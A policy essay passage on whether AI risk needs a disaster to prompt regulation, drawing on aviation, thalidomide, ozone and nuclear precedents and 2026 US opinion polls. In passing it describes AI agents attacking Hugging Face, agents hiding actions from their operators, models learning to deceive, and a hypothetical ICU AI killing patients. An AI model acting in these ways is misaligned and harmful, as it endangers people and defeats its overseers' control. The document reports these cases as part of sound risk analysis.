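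Even a good reporting system helps only if somebody acts on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing more than 60 people. Investigators later found records of dozens of very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there over the previous three years.

Aviation's rate of safety improvement would also be rather slow for AI. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident starts at 2% a year, an illustrative figure, and halves every ten years, as the risk of a flight does. The cumulative chance of at least one serious accident would still climb to about 26% before levelling off.

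### Medicines

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in Germany in November 1961, it had caused severe birth defects, most visibly short or missing limbs. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide.

The United States mostly escaped the thalidomide disaster because of Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). From September 1960 she repeatedly refused to approve the drug because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate. She did not know at first that it could harm a fetus. She could block it because a 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Congress had passed that law after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people.

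Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices. By the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble, but Kelsey's story in *The Washington Post* and photographs of the affected children revived it. President Kennedy signed the new law on 10 October 1962. It required companies to prove with proper studies that a drug works, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Previously, an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time.

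The public saw the harm thalidomide did but did not know how the drug caused it, and neither did scientists. Researchers identified the protein it binds to only in 2010. The new rule on effectiveness had little to do with the scandal, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. Kefauver and his staff already had a bill, which had lost most of its provisions on prices by the time the scandal gave them the votes to pass it. Economists have argued ever since about how many patients died waiting for good drugs that the law delayed, so public demand for safety may have done harm here too.

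Kelsey's example is directly relevant to AI because it shows that an official can prevent a disaster without foreseeing how it would happen, as long as the law puts the burden of proving safety on the company and lets the official refuse approval.

### The ozone treaty

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage it. They argued that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, and that each chlorine atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed this damage. Many Americans stopped buying the spray cans anyway, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them.

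International rules took longer. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, committing them to halve their use of CFCs before the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. When they confirmed that CFCs had caused it, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out.

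The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for acting before a disaster. The shock came from measurements of the ozone hole, not from mass casualties. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later maintained that the hole had little influence on the talks, though the publicity probably made some difference. The public pictured a gas from spray cans eating a hole in a shield, which was crude but close enough to the truth to be useful. Their understanding was also shallow, and in the early 1990s many Americans confused the ozone hole with global warming.

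The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an agreement on AI would lack. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. Like CFCs, AI has only a few leading producers, and some of them now ask for common limits. But nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that would bring the same profits, and a state that expects AI to decide wars has far more to gain by cheating than a state that wanted to keep using CFCs for cheap refrigeration.

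### Accidents that people can study

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think AI differs from the technologies that people learned to make safe. The book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, discusses the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and could see how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

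Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they say that nobody can analyze AI failures in detail. OpenAI researchers found that a flipped sign in their training code had caused their model to learn to write sexually explicit text. But finding a mistake in the code is much easier than explaining why a model that trained as planned has started to deceive people.

A more basic difference is that a plane crash leaves the rest of the world intact, so investigators can recover the wreckage and use what they learn to make other flights safer. Aviation and nuclear operators reduced risk partly by studying failures, although Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable. Both industries are poor guides to a technology whose first major failure might be irreversible. Ozone depletion is a better guide because governments could not safely wait to see the full damage there either.

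### Do governments need a disaster first?

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups often then try to widen or contain the debate. Attention is only the first step, however. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes such an event as opening a "window of opportunity", an idea from the political scientist John Kingdon. In his account, policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together, as they did for Kefauver.

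Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some of them lead to new policy. One reason is that some fields have organised experts who already know which policies they want. Seismologists and engineers could use each American earthquake to press for sturdier buildings, while hurricanes had fewer such advocates. The theory fits a sudden AI attack better than a passive loss of control, in which people slowly come to depend on AI and there is no single event to react to.

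Some people think governments will do little about AI risk until a warning shot forces them to act. The essay *Warning shots* argues that institutions tend to respond to shocks, not to forecasts alone. Americans knew in outline about Soviet advances before 1957, yet the new National Science Foundation had received only $3.5 million in its first full year, about a tenth of what its champion had proposed. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik that year, the foundation's budget tripled by 1959. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready* expresses a similar hope, that an AI system will frighten American and Chinese officials enough to make a strict global ban possible.

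*Warning shots* acknowledges that Sputnik is an awkward example for anyone who wants caution, because the shock made the United States speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect the same of AI. In its model, each competitor compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first. A disaster would harm both equally, so the harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Learning that disasters are worse than they seemed therefore doesn't change the decision, unless each competitor believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. In that case it accelerates the race, because a worse possible disaster makes winning more important. A warning shot helps only if it leads somebody to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for damage. Most people who put their hopes in warning shots expect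 governments to do this, so the model is a weaker objection than it first appears.

People may also fail to recognise a warning. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an AI system running intensive-care machines decides that its patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames the deaths on a power cut and another on a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, the public has moved on or started arguing about end-of-life care. Elmore concludes that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. The Three Mile Island accident supports her to some extent. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier, so Americans already had a way to interpret the accident, though not necessarily the right one.

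David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks no such disaster is needed. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), he puts extinction ahead of every other risk from AI, and he believes officials can come to the same view by understanding the situation. Concern has grown throughout the more than fifteen years he has followed the subject, and especially fast in 2026. Job losses could turn voters against AI even without a loss of control. He thinks most people who ignore the danger haven't been paying attention or have heard misleading accounts, and that incidents that do less harm, or public statements by experts, can fix both problems.

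Krueger also argues against the usual historical comparisons. Politicians could wait for a plane crash or a drug scandal before acting because their own lives weren't at stake. An AI that escaped control could kill them too, so he expects those who realise this to take it as seriously as a possible war. His best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

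Krueger is right that governments understood the bomb from theory, but they responded by building it as fast as they could. After the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, failed to agree on the terms, and built thousands more bombs. The example shows that officials can take an unproven danger seriously and still make it worse. The ozone case supports Krueger better, although ozone-depleting chemicals gave no country a military advantage.

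If people change their minds when something feels real to them, a realistic scenario or a film might have some of the effect of an accident without the deaths. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had left him greatly depressed, and four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. We don't know how much the film contributed to that decision.

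### The claim that humanity will rally

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has a more optimistic theory, which is that a greater danger would produce a greater effort against it. When asked in June 2025 about p(doom), the probability that AI leads to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, he said that "if p(doom) is actually high, at some point, all of humanity is aligned" in preventing it (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He called this self-modulating.

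PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) reports that Pichai also called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", and Yudkowsky and Soares quote him the same way. In the transcript, however, he says that his optimism "doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which, read literally, is not an admission that the risk is high. His next sentence begins with "but" and expresses faith in humanity, which makes more sense if he had just conceded that the risk was high. The transcript comes with a warning that it may contain errors, so it would be unfair to rely heavily on the phrase.

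In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the theory that efforts to prevent a disaster will grow with the danger. They often meet policymakers in Washington who think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem, so each side is waiting for the other to act. If everyone expects humanity to respond, fewer people have a reason to start, and the expected effort may not appear.

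They also doubt that a shock would produce a sensible response. They think even a small chance that the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unhindered around the world. Many virologists would dispute their view that this research has had negligible benefits, and the uncertainty about COVID's origin makes the pandemic an unusually unclear warning. Even so, millions of deaths did not produce a global agreement on laboratory safety. They suggest that after a disaster involving a fairly weak AI, companies might even argue that the remedy is a smarter AI. They allow that politicians could instead use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, much as some American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September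 2001 to argue for doing so. But that would require people in government who already wanted a ban.

Governments did rally over ozone, which gives Pichai some support, but they took 13 years to get from the first scientific warning to a treaty, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s. The length of task that AI agents can complete has been doubling in months, and people may not be able to undo a loss of control. For humanity to rally in time, enough people would have to notice the danger while they could still act.

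## What opinion polls show about public concern

Most Americans say AI worries them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked different questions, and in each one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can give very inaccurate results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

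Even in good surveys, the size of the majority depends on the answers people can choose from. When Pew asked in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody in the middle, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The number of optimists is unlikely to have quadrupled between June and October, so many of the 42% would probably have chosen Pew's middle answer.

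Neither question is about loss of control, so a person who fears human extinction and a person who is frustrated with customer service chatbots can give the same answer.

### How many people fear extinction

Some pollsters have asked directly about the end of humanity, with very different results. The highest figure is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%.

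In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults the same month, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" it could (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). In the ABC/Post poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. In a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

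These figures contradict each other less than they seem to. Quinnipiac's wording is that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so a person can be concerned without thinking that it probably will. Concern also depends on both how likely something is and how bad it would be. A father may be very concerned that a stranger could abduct his child, even though he knows this almost never happens. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is fair if any chance above zero counts as a risk, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Together, the polls suggest that a quarter to a third of Americans see extinction as a serious prospect and that a majority won't rule it out.

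The public is more cautious than scared about advances in AI. In a spring survey by YouGov (2026) that let people pick any number of feelings about these advances, 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". The survey was done before the summer's AI incidents, but the share who are scared would have to more than double to become a majority.

Americans also worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI agents acting on their own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Respondents who worried a great deal about both still had to choose one, so the 33% doesn't measure how many Americans worry about agents. CBS News asked about the two dangers separately in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried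 that people would use the models to harm others. The AI researchers surveyed in 2024 leaned the same way.

The ABC/Post poll asked about some less dramatic dangers that are closer to the ways people might actually lose control. It found that 73% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. It also found that 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That resembles a passive loss of control, though few respondents would have called it that.

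Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said so in a February Pew survey. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

The table lists the main American polls of 2026. Questions in quotation marks are verbatim, and the others are paraphrases.

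| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm, 34% more good | Roser |
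| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | "Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be...?" | 48% much more regulated, 27% somewhat more, 9% no change, 4% less | YouGov |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 37% equally, 9% more excited | Roser |
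| Politico, September | More than 2,000 adults | How likely is it that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two-thirds at least a moderate chance, 22% very small or none | Landymore |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Separate questions on the pace of AI and on China | Most would slow AI but not stop it, and most want the US to develop it faster than China | CBS News |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all | Quinnipiac University |
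| AP-NORC, September, published October | Adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | How high is the risk that AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |

### Whether concern rose after the summer

Polls give little evidence of whether the attack on Hugging Face in July made the public more concerned about AI. The share of people who said AI was moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February survey and 64% in AP-NORC's September survey, but the two surveys asked different questions. Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16% did, while AP-NORC's published figures leave room for almost nobody who was unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, the share was 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's, so concern seems to have fallen. Both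 comparisons are weak because nobody knows what Pew's unsure respondents would have said if they had been pushed to choose.

Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September it was 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. On this question, concern rose in the year before the summer's incidents but not after them.

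Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Nearly all the growth in concern happened in that single year, although people often describe it as steady. The latest wave ended in June, so it cannot show any effect of the July attack.

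*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 18–21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The poll began six days after Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI, when the subject was widely covered in the news, so it may have caught a temporary peak in concern. Poll results can also change considerably within weeks. In early May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast, but about three weeks later 65% said so in response to a similar question (YouGov, 2026).

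YouGov has also asked whether people are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* put the share at 36% in late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported an increase over the next year. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 41% were concerned, but the question was about "a technology" rather than AI specifically, so the result isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

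The evidence for a large jump in public concern after the summer is therefore weak. People may nonetheless have become more worried about loss of control in particular. Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life, and someone who has just read about runaway agents may still expect AI to help with their tax return. David Krueger's impression that concern grew especially fast in 2026 could also be right about experts and officials, whose views these polls don't measure.

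### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

Pollsters can find a majority for caution or for racing, depending on how they ask. Fox News reported in December 2025 that, when voters had to choose, 8 in 10 favoured careful development of AI to manage the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people in September 2026 also made respondents choose between safety and staying ahead. CBS News asked about the two separately in the same month, and most Americans wanted both to slow AI down and to develop it faster than China.

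If 100 voters all want AI to slow down and all want the United States to stay ahead of China, a pollster who asks about each wish separately will find unanimous support for both. A pollster who makes them choose will learn only which wish they would give up first. If 80 of them would rather give up the race, the headline will be that Americans prefer caution by four to one, and the wish to beat China will seem to have almost disappeared, even though all 100 voters still have it.

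A forced choice reveals more about priorities, but it assumes that the two wishes conflict. They do if China keeps going at full speed and the American lead is small, but not if both countries slow down together, as many advocates of a slower pace want. The CBS respondents may have had such an agreement in mind, or they may never have noticed the tension, and their answers don't show which.

In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Another poll found that a majority wanted to outpace China, so politicians on either side of the debate can cite a poll that supports them.

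Support for stopping AI varies just as much. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop it completely. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. These proposals attract people who would not support abolishing AI, because a pause sounds temporary and a safety evaluation sounds reasonable.

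Some poll questions are worded in a way that makes one answer hard to refuse. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% chose an option that meant accepting mistakes along the way, a condition that probably put some people off.

### Trust in companies and government

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, and just 3% had a lot. Some people also doubt these leaders' motives, but Landymore reports that only 26% in Politico's poll thought they were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt.

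In Pew's February survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Yet two-thirds of respondents in the ABC/Post poll said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 86% in the Quinnipiac poll said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. These views are compatible, because people can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still not want companies to regulate themselves.

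Confidence in the government to regulate AI seems to depend heavily on who is running it. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Most of these answers probably reflect opinions of the president rather than anything people had learned about regulators.

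In October, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans. The public broadly supports rules for AI but agrees much less on who should make them. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters would leave oversight to the technology industry, 26% to the states, 24% to Congress and 11% to the president.

### How much AI matters to voters

Voters can worry about AI and still vote on other issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

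Jain's title unfairly says that these voters "don't care". They could choose only two issues, and expenses such as rent are more immediate. Some may think that extinction is decades away, or that no candidate would do anything about it. Others may have clicked "likely" without much thought. These explanations have different implications for campaigners, but all leave politicians with little reason to fear losing votes over AI.

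A poll taken after the November 2026 midterm elections fits this pattern. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, the Republican firm that conducted the poll. AI was the least common reason for people's votes, at 1%. But when the firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

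The side opposed to data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. This is consistent with Buchanan's 1%, because more people will name an issue when they can choose several factors than when they must choose the main one.

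Opposition to data centres has little to do with loss of control. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that the leading reasons included electricity costs and water use. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Local opposition could slow AI down whatever its reasons. But a town that objects to water use may accept a data centre that uses less water, which would not make the AI inside it safer.

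### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with roughly four in ten in Britain and 16% in South Korea. Trust in regulation varied even more widely. About nine in ten Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but fewer than half of Americans did.

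These figures are a poor guide to what people abroad think about catastrophe, because Pew asked about AI in daily life. South Koreans may simply like the products. Pew also asked the question before the incidents of 2026 and did not survey China, where public opinion matters more than in most countries because Chinese companies are among the leading developers. South Korea's low figure does at least show that a rich, technologically advanced country need not become as anxious about AI as the United States. If an international agreement on AI depended on public worry, some governments would feel much less pressure than others.

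### Depth, stability and cost

It is hard to tell from a poll how much thought people gave their answers. In YouGov's spring survey, only 11% of respondents were unsure whether AI should be more or less regulated, but 30% were unsure whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. People can want more regulation without having an opinion about any particular regulation.

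The same survey asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years. Among respondents, 34% thought AI was already better at creating software, and 37% thought it would be better in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. If respondents expected AI to keep improving at anything like its recent pace, the ten-year figures would be much higher. These answers are hard to reconcile with a widespread, considered belief that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten everyone, though tests of factual knowledge can measure what people understand more directly.

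The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by only five points between 2024 and 2026, because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. If views of AI risk become as partisan as views of the government, a new president or a single speech could reverse them. AP-NORC's poll already shows signs of a partisan split, with about three-quarters of Democrats thinking AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

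The largest gap in the polling is probably whether people would make sacrifices for AI safety. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards and the Axios question about getting AI right both mention slower progress as a downside, but most Americans say they want slower progress anyway, so agreeing requires no sacrifice. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and 38% of those with jobs use them at work. A harder question would be whether they would give up a better version of a tool they rely on, or accept a loss in their retirement savings if AI companies' shares fell. Support for slowing down would almost certainly be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

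## What people know about AI, and how information changes their views

In August 2025, nearly half of Americans had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI, up from just over a third a year earlier, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025). That month, the polling firm Tavern Research and the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, tested what Americans knew about AI by asking 2,301 adults factual questions. They weighted the sample to represent the country and published the full dataset, which Punya Mishra (2026) reanalysed in *How do people think AI works?*

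Most people surveyed (86%) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but far fewer knew how it works. When asked what an AI system does when it responds to a question, only 28% correctly said that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. More people (45%) said it looks up the exact answer in a database, while 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

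Random guessing among the four answers would have been right 25% of the time. Given the survey's margin of error of 3.2 points, Americans as a group did about as well as that. Their answers weren't random, though, since 45% chose the database. Many people have a definite but mistaken idea of how chatbots work.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct this misconception. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. On a question about how AI learns to write, 39% of all respondents correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for it. Frequent users and college graduates did better on that question.

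The database answer is understandable, because many chatbots now search the web and show links, and a person who has watched one do this might reasonably conclude that it looks things up. The four answers also account for all respondents, which suggests that the survey did not offer "not sure" as an option. The survey is more than a year old, so some people may have learned more from the incidents of 2026.

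Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey that asked which technology first comes to mind when people think of AI. Chatbots were named by 29%, robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator* by 8%, and search engines by 3%. Most Americans do not think of robots first, although people who worry about AI are often accused of having watched too many films. AI agents, the systems that matter most for loss of control, are not among the answers that at least 3% of people gave.

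### Why the database belief matters

Two-thirds of Searchlight's respondents chose either the database or the script, and in both accounts the reply exists before anybody asks the question. If AI worked like that, most of the argument about losing control of it would make no sense, because a database can't act against anyone's instructions. It can contain a false entry, but engineers could fix the resulting bad behaviour by correcting that entry. They could also check the stored answers one by one, so a clean test result would be strong evidence of safety. The system would become more capable only when somebody added to it.

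A person who thinks of AI this way can still be frightened by the news that AI agents attacked Hugging Face. But she will probably assume that somebody told them to do it, and that the danger will end when the police catch that person.

Knowing the correct answer isn't enough to understand the risk either. Someone who knows only that a chatbot predicts words may decide it is harmless autocomplete. To see how it could become dangerous, that person would also need to know how developers turn a text predictor into an agent. Developers connect the model to software that runs some of its text as commands and shows it the results, so the model can rent a server or delete a file. They also train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks, which is one way it can learn to pursue something they did not intend. None of the questions Mishra discusses covers these steps.

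*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked participants about the effectiveness of AI safety tests. The researchers expected people without a background in computing or AI to know little about the subject beforehand.

### The failures people notice

People who use AI are fairly good at noticing when its answers are bad. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one scenario, Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. In another, it recommends euthanasia for a dog with diarrhoea. The scenarios illustrated 12 kinds of failure, and many were based on reported incidents. About half the participants read only the situation and had to say what could go wrong. The rest also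 read what Waso did and judged how likely that was.

When people had to think of an AI failure themselves, about 27% of their answers mentioned invented information and 28% mentioned output that was poor in some other way. Few mentioned people using AI to do harm or developers misusing data. Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise failures they can see in a chatbot's answers but often miss those that begin earlier, when a company designs, trains or releases the system.

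Participants also tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read what Waso did wrong. They seem to have reasoned from the situation, since anyone can see that a bad recipe might hurt a guest with an allergy. This common sense is useful. One participant said they had asked AI for recipes but would not do so in this case, because "It could be life and death." But common sense works best where people already know what harm looks like, and few people have experience of an agent that hides its actions from the company running it.

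The participants were probably better informed about AI than most Americans. Li and colleagues recruited them in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 93% already used generative AI. None of the 12 kinds of failure was loss of control, so the study can't show directly whether people understand it. But a loss of control would probably begin in training or in a company's deployment decisions, where these participants noticed least.

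### What happens when people hear the argument

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common objections, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after the event. Each time, they estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

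The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks the changes down by how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
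| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as we would expect if the talk told them something new. People who had heard the arguments before had already taken them into account, so their small changes don't show that the arguments are weak. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

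The survey is weak evidence about the public. The audience chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50% before the talk. Without a control group, the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from, say, a wish to agree with a confident speaker. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the paper about its effect.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three much stronger experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control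 group read none.

The extinction headlines had a small effect. They raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this rise could easily have been due to chance once the researchers corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. Without this correction, about three of the 69 would appear to succeed by luck at the usual significance threshold, even if all of them were false.

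Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was borderline significant and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

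This is good evidence that one person can worry about both kinds of harm, but a regulator has to divide its staff between them. If it has ten inspectors, each one investigating biased hiring software leaves one fewer to inspect a frontier developer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, says the experiments leave open how talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

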